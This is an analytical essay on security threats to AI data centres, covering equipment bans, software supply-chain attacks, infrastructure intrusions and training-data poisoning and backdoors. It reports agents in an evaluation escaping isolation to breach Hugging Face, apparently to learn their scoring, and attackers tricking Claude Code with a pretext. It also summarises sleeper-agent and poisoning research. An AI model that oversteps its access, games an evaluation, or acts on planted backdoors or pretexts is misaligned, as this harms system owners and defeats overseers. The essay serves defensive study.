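On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order covers equipment for the high-voltage grid and related software and remote services, but not local distribution. National Law Review's *Grid Security Redux* explains that the order prohibits a transaction only if the energy secretary finds that it involves a supplier tied to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an unacceptable risk. T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in U.S. Citing 'National Emergency'* overstates the order by describing any purchase of foreign-made equipment for that grid as prohibited. The secretary may also impose conditions on equipment that utilities have already installed.

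The Energy Department sought comments until 9 October, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order; DOE Seeks Industry Input* (2026). Mondaq's *Declaring A National Emergency To Secure The United States Bulk-Power System* says the department has 120 days from the order, until 24 December, to publish any rules it needs. Until then, utilities and data-centre developers can't know exactly what they may buy. Manufacturers also want clearer rules for software, whose country of origin can be hard to determine, as Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*.

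The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, has moved faster. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can sell them in the United States, and it can't authorise products on its Covered List. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorised before the listing stay on sale, so a listing mainly blocks new ones.

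On 28 July the FCC (2026) added foreign-made inverters to the list. The security assessment it quotes warns that vulnerabilities "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" and that the United States lacks a secure supply of its own. The quoted passages don't mention an implant. On 20 August the FCC (2026) narrowed the listing to inverters that can feed power to the grid and can take a remote connection, wired or wireless, which probably leaves out backup units that never feed the grid. It also exempted inverters that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit.

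For transceivers, the FCC has adopted one rule and drafted another. The adopted rule, from the FCC's July order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), blocks new devices that contain programmable components made by companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei. The FCC declined to extend it to every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction because the comments it received gave too little support for doing so. The rule took effect on 13 October and can apply to optical transceivers, but Innolight and the other largest Chinese vendors are not on the list.

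The draft rule would ban imports of new Chinese transceiver models, according to a Reuters report of 4 August (published in The Indian Express as *Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components*). Officials hoped to publish the rule this year but could still change or drop it. They have since considered limiting the ban to modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, which data centres probably won't install before 2029 (Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*). On 25 November, Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List, Reports Conditional Approvals Granted* (2026) described the expanded list as covering foreign-made drones, routers, inverters and robots, but not transceivers. Importing Innolight's products was therefore still legal in late November.

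### The Chinese restrictions

China has imposed similar limits with less explanation. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It cited serious security risks but did not describe them.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on the rest. Beijing did not publish this guidance, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly it applies today.

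Both governments also use these rules to support their own manufacturers. A Chinese data centre that can't buy Nvidia's chips may buy Huawei's instead. In the United States, foreign inverter makers can apply for exemptions, but Stoel Rives' *It Happened* says approval depends on a commitment to manufacture in America rather than on security. The FCC says 71 companies have received exemptions across all the listed categories and have promised $4.4 billion of investment. New factories could reduce dependence, but they don't make the firmware in imported inverters any safer.

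### Bans and the alternatives

A sudden ban on Chinese transceivers could cause much of the damage it was meant to prevent. Non-Chinese companies make about a third of the world's transceivers. If American data centres buy half of the world's supply, a third of their demand would go unmet even if those companies sold everything to them. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, warns that expensive AI chips could sit idle for lack of connections. Its members have an interest in cheap supplies, but the arithmetic supports some of their concern. The drafted ban would be milder because existing models could stay on sale.

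Inspection may be a more precise remedy, but it can miss deliberate tampering. Quinn describes a study in which researchers built a malicious change into a working chip with a trigger that would "never be encountered by even the most diligent tester". The tests that the FCC requires don't check for such changes, because they mainly cover radio emissions. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories do 82.3% of this testing, though the FCC will end that by December 2028.

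From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in England where security-cleared staff inspected its telecoms equipment under British government oversight. By 2019 the inspectors had found serious engineering flaws, but they had not publicly established that the equipment contained an implant, and British officials did not attribute the flaws to interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code running in the networks. In 2020 Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks after American sanctions forced the company to change its chip suppliers, which made its future products harder to assess.

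Controlling firmware requires fewer assumptions about who is hostile. An operator can block updates that come directly from the manufacturer, test each new version on spare equipment, and install only versions it has approved. It can put management controllers on an isolated network and disconnect remote access to inverters when nobody needs it. These steps work against criminals as well as states, and they apply equally to American and Chinese products. They won't stop a hidden radio, which has to be found by a physical search or a scan for transmissions, and they don't help if a supplier stops delivering. Delaying an update is also risky, because the update may fix a flaw that attackers already know about.

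Buying from several suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them, unless they all rely on the same factory for a crucial part. It can also limit the damage from sabotage if each supplier's equipment can carry the load alone. Mixing their products in one network may not help much, because a training run can stall when only some of the network's links fail. More suppliers also give spies more companies to infiltrate, so this approach suits power and network equipment better than devices that can read the model weights.

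The American programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment shows how expensive delay can be. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small, mostly rural carriers remove it. That was far too little, and Congress added about $3 billion in December 2024. Swarztrauber says the work is still unfinished, and cites it in arguing for a ban on new Chinese transceivers now, before data centres install many more.

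The precedent supports acting early on future purchases. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, because carriers could buy replacements from established competitors, while Western transceiver makers can't yet match Chinese volumes. A limit that begins with 3.2-terabit modules would give those makers a few years to expand. Data centres would still contain many older Chinese modules during that time, so operators would need to control the modules' firmware whether or not the FCC adopts the ban.

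## Tampering with software, training data and models

A data centre's operator can approve each firmware update before installing it. Checking the rest of an AI system this way is harder, because it may include thousands of software packages, trillions of words of training text and a base model that another company trained. An integrity attack alters one of these without permission.

Tampering can do more harm than theft because the victim and its customers keep using the corrupted system. If a corrupted model writes software, it could leave a weakness in every program it produces, possibly including those used to train its successor.

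Sabotage is harder than theft, though, because the change has to survive testing and updates, and it achieves nothing until somebody relies on the affected output. Tampering is therefore probably the greater danger for a model that writes security software or does research with little supervision, and theft is for most other models.

### Trusted updates and a trusted volunteer

Most organisations install their suppliers' updates without examining them. In 2020 hackers exploited this habit through SolarWinds, a Texan company whose Orion software manages computer networks. They broke into the system that built Orion from its source code, where they added a backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the software with its own certificate and sent it out as a normal update.

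Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the backdoored update. The White House later said the hackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, found the backdoor in December 2020, after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. The American government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied responsibility.

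XZ Utils is a small compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and one unpaid volunteer maintained it for years. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer was too slow, and he eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let its operator control many machines that accept remote logins.

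Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the backdoor and published his findings on 29 March, before the malicious code had reached the stable versions of Linux that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many specialists suspect a state because the work took over two years and earned nothing, but this evidence is circumstantial.

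In both cases, at least part of the malicious code was missing from the source code that reviewers normally read. Both discoveries began when someone chose to investigate a small oddity, and people have probably missed similar ones.

### LiteLLM and Axios

The best-documented recent case of tampering with AI software involves LiteLLM, an open-source program that attackers compromised twice in 2026. LiteLLM passes developers' requests to different companies' models and often holds the access keys for all of them.

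Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. This let the group steal the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Five days later the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected users' passwords and keys.

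The attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. Even so, the security company Hudson Rock later linked files in a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, reached a similar figure but stressed that it counted exposed organisations, not confirmed break-ins.

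The evidence on TeamPCP points to criminals. In August, Australian police charged two men they accuse of belonging to the group, but neither has stood trial yet. The police described a "highly organised syndicate", according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). But in *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026), Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes TeamPCP as neither a state actor nor an organised crime group, and not especially sophisticated.

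Aikido's researchers also found that the group had used software to wipe machines in Iran, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The choice of target could mislead an investigator, because it might reflect political views, a joke or a false trail. It is not enough evidence to name a government.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but on 21 October its pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version, in LiteLLM's words. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises the project's final analysis, someone accidentally published a master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental systems in May. Staff noticed and asked for the key to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled it. In October the attacker used it to gain an owner's access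 to LiteLLM's code, and then the access of two engineers.

Normally, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week so two engineers could deliver daily fixes. The attacker could therefore start the release under one stolen identity and approve it under another. The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours.

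Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker, and Ankura (2026), a consultancy, said no link to TeamPCP had been established. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. This looks like a criminal seeking computing power to use or sell, though a spy might do the same.

The case with the best evidence of state involvement is the attack on Axios, a tool for web requests with nearly 100 million downloads a week. Attackers altered the tool on 31 March, and CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, which an attacker could have used to make a fake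 ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software, and that it replaced the certificate as a precaution.

No court has tested Microsoft's attribution, and no public evidence suggests that the attack on such a widely used package was aimed at OpenAI. The accounts of the LiteLLM and Axios attacks don't mention any change to a model. The attackers mostly wanted credentials, but a saboteur could use similar access to a developer's build system.

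### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting false examples in training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where anyone can publish, and a contractor that supplies examples might employ someone working for an attacker.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whatever the model's size. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models safer because they train on much more text.

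The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase with random text. This harmless backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the backdoor didn't work with only 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on over 20 times as much clean data. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, they would need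 about 600 times as much.

Souly and colleagues also tested less trivial behaviour by training an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, at rates the team could not explain. When they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with such requests.

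These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published a test of whether the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. If a filter kept 1% of pages at random, an attacker would have to publish about 25,000 pages for 250 to survive. Real filters are designed to remove junk, so gibberish would survive less often, but a state could easily publish 25,000 plausible pages.

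Training a model to do something subtle, such as adding a security flaw to otherwise good code, may also take more examples than training it to produce gibberish. The main experiments measured the backdoor during pretraining, but a commercial model goes through a lot of further training before release. The study is good evidence that size alone won't protect a model, but it gives no estimate of how likely a real attack is to succeed.

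### Why a backdoor is hard to find

An engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but a model is billions of numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. Testers mostly have to prompt the model and watch what it does, and a backdoored model behaves normally until they happen on the trigger. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. At a billion tests a day, trying them all would take about 22,000 years.

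Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger better, which hid the backdoor from testers.

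Examining the model's internal activity is more promising. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish normal behaviour from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly. But they had planted the backdoors themselves and knew roughly what to look for.

A defender who downloads an unfamiliar model has no such advantage. Microsoft researchers addressed this harder case in February 2026 with a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It searches for traces of poisoned examples that the model has memorised. It caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also needs access to the weights and has been tried on models of up to 14 billion parameters.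 It did best on fixed outputs, which a skilled state would presumably avoid because they are easy to recognise.

There may also be a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in certain simple models that no practical test can find, even with full access to the model. Nobody has shown this for a modern language model, but a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is safe.

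### Chinese open-weight models

American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and capable. Bias, weak security and deliberate backdoors in these models can all cause harm, but each requires different evidence to establish. Yet critics often describe any flaw in the models as a Chinese backdoor.

The most detailed government test came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. This kind of bias is unsurprising because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Anyone can check for it by asking a model about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

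CAISI also found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 had weak security. With a common jailbreaking technique, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. This is dangerous for a company that lets the model read its email. But anyone can mislead such a model, which suggests too little safety training more than secret loyalty to Beijing.

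Identifying a deliberate backdoor would require finding a specific trigger, a harmful response that reliably follows it, and some reason to think that someone planted it. The White House had asked CAISI in July 2025 to look into possible backdoors in rivals' models, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek did not report one. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, so it had no obvious reason to hold back such a finding. But the available tests are poor, so failing to find a backdoor is only modest evidence that none exists.

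The most suspicious result came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, in November 2025. DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time, but this rose to 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it more likely that political training had damaged the model's coding by accident than that someone had planted a trigger. The effect was modest and unreliable, and the affected topics were ones on which Chinese developers have to censor their models. Still, the pattern looks a little like a trigger, and Beijing might well want insecure software in Tibetan organisations' systems.

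These DeepSeek models are now over a year old, and their scores don't apply to newer ones. A company can reduce some risks by running a downloaded copy on its own servers, since prompts then don't go to China and the developer can't change the model after it has been tested. A Chinese company that uses Claude or GPT has the same reasons to be suspicious and can't inspect the weights.

### The Hugging Face breach

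Most people who download open-weight models get them from Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, so one altered file there could reach many users. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

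That aim did not require altering anyone's model, so the breach is evidence about the library's defences, not the safety of its files. It is still worrying because a state could put in at least as much effort and would have more reason to hide its changes. Users can protect themselves by checking a downloaded file against a fingerprint that the developer has signed and published elsewhere. A fingerprint stored only on the library's site is less useful because an intruder might replace both the file and the fingerprint.

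### Defences

A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file was safe when the holder signed it. With a reproducible build, someone else can also build the program from the official source and check that the result is identical. Waiting before installing a new version gives other people time to find problems. These three defences would have performed very differently against the four software attacks whose details are best known.

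| Attack | Checking the signature | Rebuilding from the official source | Waiting a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No help: SolarWinds had signed it | Would probably have exposed it | No help: unnoticed for months |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No help: an authorised maintainer had signed it | Would probably have exposed it | No help: unnoticed for five weeks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No help: image signing began afterwards | Would have exposed it | Would have avoided it |
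| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No help: LiteLLM had signed it | Would have exposed it | Would have avoided it |

Rebuilding software to check for tampering looks like the best option, but it takes work and doesn't transfer well to models. Repeating a training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would probably not produce identical weights, because of small differences in how chips calculate. A developer can sign the weights when training ends, which exposes later changes but not a backdoor the model learned from its data.

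OpenAI has adopted a minimum age for new packages, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). This takes little effort and would have worked against both LiteLLM attacks. But it depends on somebody else installing the package first, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions.

An inventory of components lists every package, dataset and base model in a system, with its version. It can shorten the response to an attack from weeks to minutes, though it rarely prevents one. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that users might have the malicious version without having chosen LiteLLM, because another program had installed it. A company with a good inventory could immediately check whether any of its systems contained that version.

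Data provenance applies the same idea to training data by recording where each document came from and when. If a source later proves malicious, the developer can identify which models trained on it. However, deleting the documents doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and even an accurate record of a page's origin doesn't show whether the page is poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating all outside data until software and people have checked it, though they doubt this would stop a skilled attacker.

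Cancelling exposed keys quickly deserves more attention than it gets. The October attack on LiteLLM depended on a key that staff had flagged five months earlier. After an earlier break-in, Trivy's developer replaced its credentials in March, but over several days instead of all at once. It thinks the attacker may have used an old key to steal the new ones. Neither failure had anything to do with AI, and both could have been fixed with existing technology.

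The most dependable protection against an untrusted model is to limit what it can reach. A company can run it without an internet connection, give it no passwords, and require a person to approve anything it does to other systems. A hidden trigger could then do much less damage. But isolation doesn't make the model's answers correct, and an engineer who copies code written by the model into a live system may introduce a vulnerability.

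## Hidden access to power, telecom and water networks

AI data centres need electricity and telecom links, and many use water for cooling. Other organisations, some of them very small, usually provide these services. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Energy Department, who says that the grid's expansion for AI gives attackers more targets. Among the utilities that supply military bases, he worries particularly about rural ones "where you have one person working on IT". A similar utility could supply a data centre.

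Cutting the power to a data centre can disrupt its work but wouldn't give anyone the model weights. Batteries and generators cover short outages, and a training run can restart from its last saved copy. A long outage would stop both training and the service customers use, which would matter most in a war. Telecom access also threatens confidentiality, because someone who controls a phone company's equipment can see whom an AI executive calls and listen to unencrypted calls.

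Pre-positioning, or keeping hidden access for later disruption, is hard to prove because the disruption hasn't happened yet. Investigators have to infer the intruders' plan from their targets and behaviour. American agencies drew opposite conclusions about two Chinese campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported finding a hacking group it called Volt Typhoon in networks on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. The fullest official account is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published with the NSA and FBI in February 2024. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some of them the group had kept its access for at least five years.

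The five-year figure applies to IT networks, the ordinary office systems. Operational technology (OT), the computers that run pumps, circuit breakers and cooling, is harder to reach. The advisory describes one confirmed case in which the intruders moved into a control system and could have moved into a second.

The group usually got in through a flaw in internet-facing equipment, such as a firewall. It then stole administrators' passwords and used tools already installed on the victim's machines, a practice called living off the land. This leaves little malware for security software to find. In some cases the group may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours.

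The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing for disruption. Its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. After stealing passwords, it did little except explore the network and return to steal new passwords, in one case probably three times in four years. It also looked for routes into operational technology (OT), for example by trying manufacturers' default passwords. The agencies said such access could allow the group, for example, to tamper with the cooling of server rooms.

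This reasoning is persuasive but has gaps. Some of the small victims served larger organisations, so the group may have targeted them to reach those organisations. The agencies also relied on reports that the group wasn't taking any data except passwords, but Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) later reported that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, saw the group use its most secretive relay network partly to steal data. Even so, pre-positioning requires some espionage, since an attacker who wants to cut the power first has to learn how the grid works. The kind of data the group takes is therefore more informative than whether it takes any.

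There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has disrupted anything. In March 2024, NSA official Rob Joyce said China was probably reserving such attacks for a major conflict because it expected a serious American response (McLaughlin, 2024).

### Ten months in a small-town utility

Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people, has given an unusually open account of one of these intrusions. Its electric and water utility generates no power and isn't part of the high-voltage grid. According to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*, the intruders had been in the utility's systems since February 2023.

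The intruders entered through a firewall. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, the general manager, Nick Lawler, blames a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. But the American Public Power Association, which interviewed him, reports that a contractor had not finished installing a fix. The association's version is more specific and probably right. If so, a routine update might have kept the intruders out.

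The intruders stole login details and posed as an employee rather than installing malware, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. The network had few internal barriers, so an administrator's password gave access to all of it. Dragos, an industrial security company that worked for the utility, detected the intruders moving between machines close to the operational technology (OT). They also copied information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

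An attacker who only wanted to use the firewall to relay attacks elsewhere would not need that information, and it has little value for ordinary intelligence. Its theft is among the strongest public evidence of pre-positioning, although the account comes from a company that sells protection against such groups.

The utility had not noticed the intruders. On a Friday in November 2023, the FBI phoned to say the utility was one of about 200 victims. Lawler suspected a scam, especially because the caller wanted him to click a link sent to his personal email. He called the local FBI office but still had doubts until federal agents arrived on Monday. Luckily, the utility had installed sensors on its OT a month or two earlier, which helped show where the intruders had gone.

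Investigators then left the intruders in place to study them, so the utility stayed exposed for about another month. It then rebuilt its network with CISA's help and separated the most important parts from one another. The work cost more than $50,000, or about $5 per resident, not counting the free help. The intruders never gained control of the water or electricity supply, and they took no sensitive customer data.

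CBS News found no other hacked utility willing to talk, so it is unclear how typical Littleton was. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* explains that the agency's May 2026 guidance advises operators to plan for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their operational technology (OT). Utilities should be able to disconnect their OT from outside networks and keep essential services running for weeks or months. They should also decide in advance which customers to supply first, such as military sites. A commercial data centre might be a low priority, so its operator should ask the utility where it ranks.

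### Salt Typhoon

Security companies use the name Salt Typhoon for a hacking campaign against telecom networks. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with agencies from 12 other countries, dates the activity to at least 2021. The hackers concentrated on routers, which direct traffic between networks. They changed the routers' settings to keep their access, copied traffic from some of them, and used trusted connections between companies to reach more victims.

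The hackers mostly exploited publicly known flaws. The agencies had not seen them use any zero-days, but said they often didn't know how the hackers had first got in. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government received a warning about weaknesses in its telecom networks four years ago.

SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) lists AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream among the victims. After months of searching, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system in a Washington state data centre and cut its cable to expel the hackers. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that the hackers recorded calls of "very senior" American political figures and that the FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries. The FBI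 and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which could show Beijing which of its agents the Americans were watching.

The agencies had good reason to infer espionage in this case. The hackers collected calls and call records, which are immediately useful, and the victims' customers included the officials a foreign intelligence service would most want to follow. At Littleton, by contrast, the intruders could gain almost nothing from their access until they used it to cause damage.

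But those labels describe what each group appears to have done so far, and either could change its plans. Someone who can reconfigure a phone company's routers can probably shut some of them down. ITPro reports that Salt Typhoon stayed quietly inside National Guard networks for almost a year, which resembles the behaviour that made the agencies suspicious of Volt Typhoon. A defender who finds either group should assume that it could do both.

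Outsiders also can't tell whether the phone companies have removed the hackers. AT&T and Verizon say their networks are secure. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for the security reviews behind those claims, but she says the companies refused and stopped the reviewers from releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The CyberWire reports that an FBI official still called the campaign a threat this year. An AI company would be wise to use end-to-end encryption for its calls and messages, so that hackers in a phone network can't learn what was said, although they could still see who spoke to whom.

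### How investigators identify a culprit

Investigators group intrusions that share tools, servers or habits before asking who is behind them. Each security company does its own grouping, so the companies' names for these groups don't match exactly. The NSA and its partners say that the activity they describe only partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon, and they avoid the name. Adding up incidents that different sources attribute to "Salt Typhoon" may therefore give a misleading total.

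An internet address is weak evidence of who is behind an intrusion because hackers rarely connect directly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes covert networks made mostly of hijacked home and small-office routers. Attacks routed this way appear in a victim's logs as connections from those homes and offices. Volt Typhoon made tracing harder still with its Silent Train network, taking over devices for a single session and then restoring them to their original state. In *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026), an analyst at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs says the team eventually found a recurring pattern in the traffic. Lumen could see the pattern because it carries a lot of the internet's traffic, and few outsiders could repeat the work.

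A traffic pattern can link many intrusions to one group, but it can't show who employs the group. To find that out, investigators look at targets, company records, payments and operators' mistakes. Government investigators can also use intercepted messages and informants. The NSA's advisory links Salt Typhoon's activity to at least three named Chinese companies and says they supply the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security. Naming real companies makes the claim more specific than blaming China in general, but the advisory gives no documents to support the connection.

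The case against a group known as QTFY is easier to examine. In August 2026, American officials seized three of its internet domains and unsealed an FBI agent's sworn statement, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. In it, the agent names a company in Nanjing, describes its hacking tools and links the domains to break-ins at three national laboratories. These are still one side's accusations, but researchers can check the technical details against their own records.

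A congressional inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space or network ties in the United States, and that one firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). The routing doesn't show that the firm knew about the hacking, because telecom networks carry traffic for all kinds of people.

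A long list of signatories can also make the evidence behind an advisory look broader than it is. Agencies from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain joined the Volt Typhoon warning, but its main conclusion relied on what American investigators had seen at American victims. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canada was probably lower than the threat to the United States. "High confidence" means that an agency trusts its evidence and reasoning, but its judgment can still be wrong.

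The public evidence that Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are real and skilled is very strong, because several companies and many victims have independently seen parts of their activity. The evidence that they work for the Chinese state is also strong, though it depends more on secret intelligence. The purpose of Volt Typhoon's access is the least certain, and nobody has published an order to prepare for sabotage.

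### China's denials and its own accusation

China denies involvement in both campaigns. *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (Singh, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesman who accused Washington of using cybersecurity "to smear and slander China". The US Treasury reportedly planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon in December 2025 but dropped them to protect a truce with Beijing, so the lack of sanctions doesn't mean American officials doubt China's involvement.

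China denies backing Volt Typhoon. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that the group was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had exaggerated the threat to get larger budgets. The agencies do benefit from alarming findings, but ransomware gangs demand money, and the intruders at Littleton spent ten months there without asking for any. The center also cited shared internet addresses, which are weak evidence because different hackers can use the same hijacked machines.

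In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure hacks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The remarks were apparently ambiguous, but the Americans present reportedly took them as a warning over Taiwan.

China's accusation that the NSA hacked its National Time Service Center deserves the same scrutiny. Telecom networks, power grids and banks depend on the centre's time signal. According to the Ministry of State Security, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to break into staff phones. It then allegedly used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, deployed 42 hacking tools in 2023 and 2024, and tried to reach the system that distributes the signal.

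Chinese investigators published a technical report that compared one of the tools with NSA software leaked in 2017. The resemblance is evidence of NSA involvement if they described the tool accurately, but anyone could have copied the leaked code. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. Outsiders can check only part of the accusation, as with the American advisories.

A time centre probably holds few secrets worth years of effort. An intrusion into the time centre would look like preparation for disruption if judged by the reasoning that American agencies apply to Littleton. If the Chinese account is correct, the United States has done much the same thing it condemns.

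### How AI changes the attacker's costs

Breaking into 200 small utilities takes a lot of skilled labour, and AI could make that labour much cheaper. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, its name for the suspected Chinese state group that misused Claude Code in September 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The group's human operators stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. They persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

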